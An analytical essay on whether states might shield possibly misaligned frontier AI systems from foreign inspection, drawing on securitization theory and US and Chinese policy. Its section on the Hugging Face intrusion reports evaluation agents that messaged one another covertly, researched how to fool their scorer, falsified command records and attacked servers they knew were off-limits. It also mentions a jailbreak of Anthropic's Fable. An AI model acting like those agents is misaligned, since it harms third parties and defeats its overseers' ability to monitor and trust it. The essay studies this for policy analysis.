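# States shielding their own possibly misaligned AI systems on national-security grounds

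## What it means for a state to shield an AI system

The most capable AI systems run in data centres on some state's territory, and their developers are subject to some state's law, but the systems can cause harm in other countries. If a system built in one country breaks into computers in another, the injured country can complain, but only the first country's government can order the developer to open its records or switch the system off. That government might refuse because the system has become too valuable to its own security, even though the system may be pursuing goals that nobody gave it. No government is known to have protected a system that it had itself found to be dangerous in this way, so much of the subject rests on analogy and forecast.

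Suppose a company in State A has a new and very capable AI system. States B and C present evidence, mostly records from computers in their own territory, that copies of the system have been entering networks without authorization while evading the company's staff. B and C ask A to let their experts examine the system and to suspend it in the meantime. A answers that the matter concerns its national security.

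The system in this story is a *frontier system*, one at or near the highest capability reached so far. B and C claim that it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. A system can therefore be misaligned even when it aims at exactly the result its users asked for, if it gets there in a way none of them would have allowed. Misalignment is a weaker charge than *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Some writers reserve that phrase for something far worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses it to mean that AI disempowers humanity altogether. A is the *host state* because it has legal authority over the developer or over the computers that run the system. If one country has authority over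 the developer and another over the computers, there are two host states to persuade. B and C are the *requesting states*.

### The definition and its degrees

A host state shields an AI system when four conditions are met: another state asks for the system to be inspected, restricted or shut down; there is some evidence that the system is misaligned; the host state uses its powers to refuse or obstruct the request; and it gives a security reason for doing so. *Shielding* is a working label, not a legal term.

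All of these conditions are necessary. If nobody has made a request, A is only keeping information to itself. If B and C have no evidence, A may be refusing rivals who simply want a look at its best technology. Obstruction counts as well as refusal because A could promise full cooperation and then delay visas for months. If A cites only trade secrets or cost, the dispute is commercial and the usual procedures for such disputes apply. A security reason changes how the refusal is argued. Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. A government that has won that acceptance will feel much less need to explain itself.

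A state can refuse to varying degrees. In the mildest form, A withholds information. Its officials have the company's incident logs but do not share them, and B and C cannot tell whether A is hiding something or has nothing to share. A refuses more openly when it denies access, either by turning inspectors away or by forbidding the company to let them test the system. A stronger form is legal protection for the developer, such as an order that stops it from answering a foreign court. Next is diplomatic cover, in which A publicly contests the evidence, blocks a resolution and presses its allies to stay out of the dispute. In the most severe form, A retaliates against those who ask, for example by cutting B off from its chips or cloud services until B drops the complaint.

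The steps are ordered by how much they strain relations between the states, which is a poor guide to how well they work. Quiet withholding may protect a system better than open threats, because the developer usually holds the records that would settle the question, and critics find it harder to organise against a government that says little.

### What shielding is not

Racing is one of several things states already do with AI that resemble shielding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term for rapid development of powerful AI by states and companies out of perceived geopolitical, security or commercial interest. In one of its scenarios, the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. A state could do all of that without anyone having asked it to stop, so racing is not in itself shielding. But the paper also lists a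 reduced ability to notice signs of danger among the drawbacks of racing. A state that races is therefore more likely to host a system that others complain about, and less likely to have done the tests that could answer those complaints.

Ordinary secrecy is also distinct from shielding. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month. A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended the secrecy, arguing that the tests give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Such secrecy applies to everyone and precedes any complaint. It would become shielding if B presented evidence against a particular system, asked for its test results, and received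 no answer.

A government that takes over an AI company changes who gives the orders there, but the takeover doesn't determine whether foreigners can inspect the company's systems. The government may even have stepped in to shut a system down. A ban on foreign use keeps foreigners from a system's benefits and need not limit their scrutiny of it. But if B's testers could only study the system as paying customers, a ban on foreign customers also ends their tests. Whether A was shielding the system then depends on whether B had presented its evidence before the ban, and on what A said in response.

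### Hard cases

Suppose A takes the complaint seriously, has its own testers examine the system and restricts its use at home, but lets nobody from B or C inspect it. B and C asked for both restriction and inspection, and it makes sense to judge the two requests separately. A has granted the restriction, so it shields the system only from inspection.

The importance of that partial refusal depends on how far outsiders can trust A's own check, and American practice in 2026 suggests why they might hesitate. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that called on major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, the review was to cover only "closed" models, which developers keep under tight control. The government's testing body, formerly the Center for AI Standards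 and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign government can see neither the method nor the results of the American tests, so it has little basis for relying on them, though none of this shows that the tests are bad.

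A second difficulty is that A may sincerely believe that its system is safe and that B and C have misread their logs. A still shields the system, because the definition depends on how A responds to evidence, not on what A privately believes. Outsiders cannot observe a government's beliefs, and a government with a large stake in a system has a strong motive to believe it is safe. One consequence of this definition is that shielding is not automatically wrong. B may have exaggerated its evidence to obtain A's secrets, in which case A would be right to refuse. "Some evidence" therefore has to mean more than an accusation, such as forensic records or test results that a disinterested expert would think worth following up. The much graver charge that a government knowingly protects a misaligned system requires proof of what the government knew.

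Then there is the government that wants to protect a profitable company and only talks about security. This counts as well, since the definition requires a security reason given and not one sincerely held. The motive still matters for anyone trying to change A's mind, because a government worried about revenue will respond to different offers from one worried about war. In practice the two are hard to pull apart. When Trump spoke in the summer of 2026 about restricting AI models after a run of security incidents, he warned against a position where "all of a sudden we come in second to China", The Standard reported. That could be a remark about markets or about military power, and probably it was about both. (He was talking about domestic rules. No foreign request was on the table, so the remark is not an instance of shielding.)

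### The Hugging Face intrusion and the trouble with evidence

B and C need evidence of misalignment. An episode from July 2026 shows how hard it would be to produce evidence that A could not dispute.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent (a copy of a model that works by itself on a computer) a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit that particular flaw to fetch a secret string, the "flag". Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access. It had also switched off the safeguards it puts on its commercial products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

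Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to leave one another messages inside a shared software store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet and found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the company, running commands on dozens of its servers and copying four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. After an internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the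 next day.

The two investigations emphasize different motives for the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a test's reward in a way the test's designers did not intend. According to the report, the agents went looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it, rather than for solutions. The agents had already worked out how to reconstruct the flag for any task, but they held back because they believed, based on the published paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way.

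The numbers behind this are uncertain, because the investigators had an AI model sort the agents and had no time to check the sorting in detail. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the model classed understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for roughly 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also reports the central fact, that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. According to the same paper, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its flag. The agents therefore did not raise their scores by breaking into another company.

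The difference between the two motives matters because looking up the answers is a familiar fault in AI systems, while researching how to deceive the examiner is much closer to what B and C mean by a system evading its operators. The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack took part in it, though Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined outright. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. When the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to trick the automatic scorer, not a human reader.

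A security official in State A who wants to see a containment failure can find plenty of support in these findings. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the affair a "security incident during model evaluation". The technical report describes misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial product. People also made mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals. According to OpenAI's own chronology, on-call staff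 traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June and advised that the run need not stop. Even an employee of Hugging Face, the victim, who helped write its account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as quoted by Fortune (2026). On this reading, A needs better containment, and foreign inspectors have nothing to look for.

A worried official can cite the same documents. By late August OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot". The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the intrusion. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had fed into the main model. It found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of it. Cotra (2026), one of the three outside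 investigators, went much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information happened to be useful for that.

The containment reading explains how the agents got out but does little to explain why they tried. It is hard to accept as the full explanation, because OpenAI's findings about training suggest a tendency that the model would have on any other computer. Cotra's comparison is also hard to accept as it stands. It is a personal judgement, and the danger she draws from it relies on a forecast that agents will be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within about six months. The episode also did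 not amount to loss of control, or at least not for long. The agents went undetected for days, but once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down the research models by 23 July, except for one overlooked version that it caught on 29 July. A government can accept the evidence about training, reject the forecast, and take almost any position between these two views.

OpenAI cooperated with this investigation, giving the investigators six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Even so, OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that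 had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has said that a full inquiry into such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought the terms far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access American air-crash investigators get.

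B and C would start with much less evidence. Like other victims of an intrusion, they would have only its traces, which show what the agents did but not why. In July, before any outsider had read the transcripts, the usual explanation was that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers. Cotra believed this too until she saw the transcripts. In the case of States A, B and C, the transcripts are on computers in A. If A refuses access, the evidence stays thin, and A can then cite the thin evidence as its reason for refusing.

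## How a technology comes to be treated as a matter of national security

When State A turns away experts from B and C, it needs a reason that its own people will accept, and national security is the most powerful one available. A can use it only if someone began making the case long before the complaint arrived and persuaded enough people that AI belongs with armies and borders, rather than with medicines or aircraft, which other countries' regulators routinely examine.

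### Securitization and its critics

The standard account of how an audience is persuaded to treat something as a security matter comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading figures of the "Copenhagen School". A speaker with some authority claims that something valuable, called the *referent object* and most often the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, that ordinary politics would not allow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the school's summary that this process, securitization, takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game".

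In State A, a minister might tell parliament that the country will fall under a rival's power if it loses its lead in AI, and that the government must therefore be free to keep foreign inspectors out. The minister is the speaker, parliament the audience and the country the referent object. Securitization theory calls the speech a "securitizing move", an attempt that succeeds if parliament accepts the argument. The threat doesn't have to be real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that success means only that the portrayal of a threat has persuaded people.

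In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the word performs the act. A representative of the state who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver likened pressing unwanted change on a ruling elite to playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. He also doubted that problems such as environmental damage were always better handled as security problems, because that label invites state involvement and frames them in terms of attack and defence.

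"Securitization and Desecuritization" (1995) defines a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) adds that an audience must accept the declaration. When a government quietly refuses another state's request about an AI system, its parliament may never hear about the correspondence, and the audience could be a dozen officials who already agree with one another.

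The 1998 definition also requires exceptional measures, including emergency action and a break with the rules. But Floyd reports in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* that critics have noticed governments in liberal democracies often meet a threat without doing anything exceptional. A could refuse inspectors under an ordinary clause of a treaty or statute without breaking any rule. On a strict reading of the 1998 definition, this refusal would not count as securitization, so the theory would miss some of the most likely cases of shielding.

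Scholars of the "Paris School" avoid this problem by looking for security in the daily routine of bureaucracies, in their files and surveillance systems, more than in speeches. Balzacq (2010) describes the security label as a slogan that a dominant group uses to decide who needs protection and who can be sacrificed. In State A, the routine might start when an agency classifies the company's test records. Then the engineers get security clearances, and the army starts using the model. When B's letter arrives, the official who opens it cannot legally share the records, and refuses without asking whether the system is dangerous. This invented case fits the mildest form of shielding, the quiet withholding of information, much better than the minister's speech does. Shielding that develops this way may also be harder to undo, since nobody made a claim that they could take back.

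### From the frame to the refusal

According to one argument, talk of security leads states to shield their AI systems. Leaders present a lead in AI as necessary for the nation's survival, and their audience believes them. Any limit on the country's best system then counts as harm to the nation, and a foreign government that asks for one looks hostile, so refusing becomes almost automatic. The argument is plausible, but any of its steps could fail.

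Some American officials write as if survival were at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They used the results to distinguish a language of threat, which names an enemy and calls for urgent action, from a language of risk, which describes diffuse dangers and proposes to manage them.

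Some offices used more language of militarization, and others more language of regulation. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, contains 696 references to China. Militarization made up 10.67% of its codings and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. In a 2020 report from the Congressional Research Service, which informs legislators, militarization made up 43.7%. Two of the 25 texts used neither language and treated AI as an ordinary political subject.

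The paper suggests that an institution's mandate shapes its language. The president's politics may matter too, but the paper includes too few texts to tell. Because its 25 texts were hand-picked, the percentages show that the language of threat exists in American government, but not how common it is. The two texts with the heaviest military language came from bodies that can only advise, whereas the executive order, which required developers to report on their training and test results, used the language of risk.

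In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) uses the Copenhagen School's framework to argue that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The government draws on old anxieties about the country's technology and on the regime's concern for its own security, both heightened by great-power rivalry. If Zeng is right, a Chinese official who calls AI vital to the nation may simply want a provincial government to fund it. Zeng thought that presenting AI this way could backfire by turning China's AI industry inward.

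The broadest comparison gives a rather different picture. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and measured which words keep company. Their software slid a window of 15 words along the texts and scored each pair of words:

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

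Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to be certified, the United States as a system to be optimised, and China as infrastructure to be kept stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three use the same words for different things and would struggle to coordinate even if they wanted to.

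The European result is based on a lot of text, but the American one is based on very little. Each appearance of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" occurs in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so its association with "safety", the closest in American policy, seems to rest on one sentence. "Stability" occurs in 135 Chinese windows, or about nine appearances. The conclusion that the three powers cannot be competing over a single asset because they do not govern the same object also goes further than the data. Two states can regulate chatbots quite differently at home and still both want the most capable system in the world.

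Still, no word for an enemy or a rival appears among the 50 or so leading terms for any of the three. These texts give little sign that anyone saw AI as a race for survival, whereas that idea dominates the security commission's report. Biden's order is in both collections, so the contrast comes mainly from the other documents each pair of authors chose.

There is less evidence that audiences believe the claim, because counting words in official texts measures how often speakers make it, not whether listeners accept it. Zeng considers the security language helpful in convincing Chinese actors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a consensus across both American parties that the country must not lose the AI race. But it also mentions a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states, which Congress considered after supporters warned that China would otherwise win. The proposal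 tested the argument directly, and Congress did not enact it. People can believe in the race and still reject a measure justified by it. Voters would probably accept a refusal to admit foreign inspectors more easily, though, since they would give up nothing they can see.

### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest account of how limits on AI come to be seen as harmful. He describes an underlying belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI and can fix any problems afterwards. Once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, he argues, they treat a policy choice with several reasonable answers as a yes-or-no question of survival, and leniency towards the companies becomes the only patriotic answer. Companies also use this reasoning, and he quotes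 a submission in which OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security. If every major power reasons like this, each removes its safeguards out of fear of the others, and all of them end up less safe.

The belief depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri thinks are false. The first is that a lead lasts, but he says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow companies down, but he thinks clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that speed makes a country safer, but he argues that a race without rules spreads the means for information warfare and biological weapons and ends with the deployment of systems nobody can control.

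This is a good argument against the policy, but it gives little reason to expect governments to abandon it. Abiri says the belief survives because it suits companies and politicians. His point about short leads could also make shielding more likely. If A's lead will last only a year, suspending the system for three months while foreign experts examine it would use up a quarter of that lead. An official who accepted Abiri's figures could decide that so brief a lead isn't worth a quarrel with B, or could decide that A has no time to lose and shouldn't stop first with a rival so close behind.

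His evidence from China also shows that treating AI as a security matter doesn't remove every limit on it. Party leaders describe AI as a strategic technology. When Beijing relaxed its draft rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped blanket licensing but kept the rules that protected the Party, including security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content control. Governments treat a limit as harm to the nation when it slows the country down, but as protection when it guards something they fear for. Foreign requests would have to be seen as protection.

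A foreign request will look hostile partly because of the idea of security itself. Wæver describes security as the field in which states threaten each other, challenge each other's sovereignty and try to impose their will. An official who has spent a career in that field will naturally see B's letter in those terms. In a public statement of this kind, reported by Abiri, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. However, the ambassador was complaining about barriers to technology, not answering a request to inspect a dangerous system. It must also matter which state makes the request. A close ally with no frontier developer of its own gains no lead by asking A to pause, so A's officials would find it harder to see the request as a plot. None of the discourse studies tests this.

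### When the system is the threat

A serious objection to the whole argument is that the threat a security claim needs does not have to be foreign. If A's leaders said that the system itself endangered the nation, the exceptional measures would be to seize the data centre, switch the system off and perhaps ask B for its logs.

Officials can frame AI as a matter of national security in two ways, and in both they say they want to save the nation. In the race frame, the threat is a rival, and AI matters because the nation supposedly depends on it. Officials then start to protect the AI system for the nation's sake, until it becomes a referent object (something to be protected) in its own right and they treat harm to it as harm to the country. In the other frame, the system itself is the threat. Officials can therefore cite "national security" to justify opposite orders about the same system.

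Scientists have mostly tried to get AI treated as a threat to all of humanity. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scholars call this *macrosecuritization* when what is to be protected is as large as humanity, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found it in most of the technical and scientific texts they studied. Such efforts have a poor record. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who concluded that past attempts failed mainly because rival great powers put their own power ahead of humanity's survival.

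But a government that does not care about humanity can still fear an AI system as a threat to itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to biological weapons, which states first gave up for reasons of national security, before negotiating a convention against them. The United States ended its programme to make adversaries less likely to get such weapons, and this made everyone else safer. States also share an interest in keeping their monopoly on force, which an AI system that nobody can control would threaten in any country. Giving up biological weapons is a precedent for self-interested restraint, but an imperfect one, because a frontier system earns money and does useful work every day. A government that gives up such a system loses far more than it would by giving up a weapon it hopes never to use.

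A government can see a technology as a threat and still worry about falling behind in it. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success made China anxious about both falling behind and the regime's ideological security. China responded by regulating generative AI at home while pushing its own developers forward. This partly supports the objection that governments restrict technologies they fear. However, the system that caused the alarm was American. A government can easily call a rival's product dangerous, so the case is weak evidence of whether it would say the same of its own best system.

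According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, which frame wins depends on how dangerous officials believe AI to be, how hostile they feel towards rivals, and how large an advantage they expect from advanced AI. A government's view of its own country's position may also matter. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that since 2017 Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth as the leadership's view of its technological standing and its economy changed. If a government that feels secure in its lead is freer to worry about its systems, the state with the most advanced system might be easier to persuade than the one in second place. This is a guess based on domestic regulation, and a leading state that sees the runner-up catching up would not feel secure.

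Where the damage occurs probably matters more than any of this. If the system had been breaking into A's own ministries, A's leaders would readily see it as a threat. In the case of A, B and C, the intrusions happened abroad, while A keeps the benefits. A's officials could also interpret the intrusions in more than one way, as they could with the Hugging Face intrusion. Which interpretation prevails could then depend on which office handles the complaint, since a regulator would tend to see a faulty product and a defence ministry a rival asking for access.

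### Whether official language predicts official conduct

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record how governance is meant to work, and that enforcement may differ. A more basic problem is that the policies themselves can be revoked. Their American material includes President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, so a forecast of American policy based on that order would have been wrong within fifteen months.

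Neither they nor Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared a government's language with its later answer to a foreign request, so nobody can tell from these studies how often one leads to the other. The causation may also run the other way. A government that has already decided to refuse, perhaps to protect a profitable company, will use the language of security because it ends the discussion. In that case the speeches result from the decision and come too late to predict it.

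A president who has told the country that its survival depends on winning at AI will find it politically harder to let foreigners switch off the leading system, and one who has warned of uncontrollable machines will find it harder to defend one. Speeches therefore give some indication of which answer to a foreign shutdown request would be politically easier. Laws, budgets and classification rules are better evidence, because they bind the officials who would handle the request and are harder to reverse than a speech.

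## Frontier AI in American and Chinese security policy

The United States and China both have many orders and statutes on AI. Both governments have protected their developers from some demands while imposing others, occasionally in the same month. Neither adopted any of these measures in response to a foreign state's complaint about a misaligned system, but the measures show which powers a government would already have if it received such a complaint, and how it has used those powers on its own companies.

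### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's action plan

In his National Security Memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI systems faster and to protect American developers from foreign espionage. He also made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the companies' main contact for voluntary tests before release. Its testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. Including autonomous malicious behaviour comes close to naming misalignment as a security matter. The firm prohibitions applied to the government itself. For example, a companion framework forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

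President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, was mostly about cutting regulations and building data centres faster. But it also included government testing of frontier models for national-security risks and research on interpreting and controlling those models. Testing had support in both parties. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many recommendations of a House task force led jointly by a Republican and a Democrat matched the plan, including one to advance the evaluation of AI.

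Trump signed an export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), on the same day he released the plan. The order presents worldwide adoption of American AI, standards and "governance models" as a way to secure the country's "continued technological dominance". A government that wants its own standards used everywhere has little reason to let another state inspect its systems against different ones. Neither the plan nor the order required developers to submit their systems for testing.

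### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Trump administration used security law against Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, after the company had insisted on limits to the government's use of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these limits because he feared that the models could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February of endangering national security and labelled it a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government forbid its contractors to use a company's products. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government made two formal designations in March under different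 statutes, so Anthropic had to fight them in two courts.

Anthropic said that the government was punishing it for speaking out. A federal judge in California agreed in August, finding that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could interfere with software the military relied on. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted that argument in September, by two votes to one, in the case about the other statute. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but held that a supply-chain risk depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons, and Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude.

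The evidence for the risk was fairly thin. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also cited times when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, which still lets it sell to agencies outside the Defense Department.

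This is close to the opposite of shielding, since the government expelled a domestic system from its defence work and tried to make contractors do the same. But the court's majority accepted that a developer might hold its own model back, and that this was a danger. On the court's reasoning, if a developer suspected that a system in military use was misaligned and wanted to limit what it could do, the developer's ability to impose that limit would be a security risk, whatever its motive.

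### The orders of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, established government reviews of new models lasting up to 30 days. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In return, the government accepts duties of confidentiality, and the two sides jointly choose which partners get early access. The order expressly rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

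The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". But the order's drafters had attacks by people in mind. The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, so a powerful and perfectly obedient model would qualify, while a weaker one that deceived its operators might not. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It is hard to see who could be prosecuted under that instruction in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where nobody had told the agents to attack.

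Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details of the White House's unpublished framework for evaluating AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and lists as one open question whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a rule that nobody outside the group can read already determines part of the answer to B and C's request.

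Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies, which replaced Biden's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) chiefly requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether a company could disable a system with government approval, or only modify it. In either case, a developer that found a fault in a system the military relied on could not withdraw it without the government's knowledge. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of at most a year.

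In the memorandum, Trump required agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. He also ordered research into these properties and standard methods for testing them. A misaligned system would fail to meet this requirement, so an American official who wanted to stop one could cite the same memorandum as an official who wanted to keep it running. But the people who would apply the requirement also depend on the system. The memorandum's definition of an "AI incident" covers lost performance, lost data, malfunctions and hostile attacks, which fits a broken system better than a capable one with the wrong goals.

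EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) raises a separate civil-liberties objection, that the memorandum claims to support constitutional rights but does little to protect them while it speeds up the use of AI. The White House says earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and made the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers. Such dependence also poses some safety risk, because a government can suspend a system more easily when it can turn to another supplier.

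### The halt to CAISI's public reports

According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others ordered CAISI, the government's own testing body, in the same month to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the executive order into effect. The White House had already told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies.

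A White House spokeswoman described the work as a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting the public while promoting innovation. Some officials, however, said that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation and that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The companies do not seem to have asked for silence. OpenAI supported CAISI in talks with the administration and publicly proposed giving it more money and duties. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, worried that excessive testing by any agency would slow companies down.

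The halt withheld information about models from everyone, including American researchers, but did not restrict any model. This is a practical loss for B and C, because CAISI's public reports were one of the few sources on an American system's abilities that a foreign government could read without asking permission. Analysts consulted by the newspaper doubted that findings would still reach the public if security agencies gained more control, and by then the agencies had gained it.

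### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trump disclaimed any licensing power in Executive Order 14409. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two frontier systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

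Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The government worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round those safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that a trusted partner, identified by CNN as Amazon, had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, calling the problem narrow and the jailbreaks simple. It said that other public models had similar weaknesses and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

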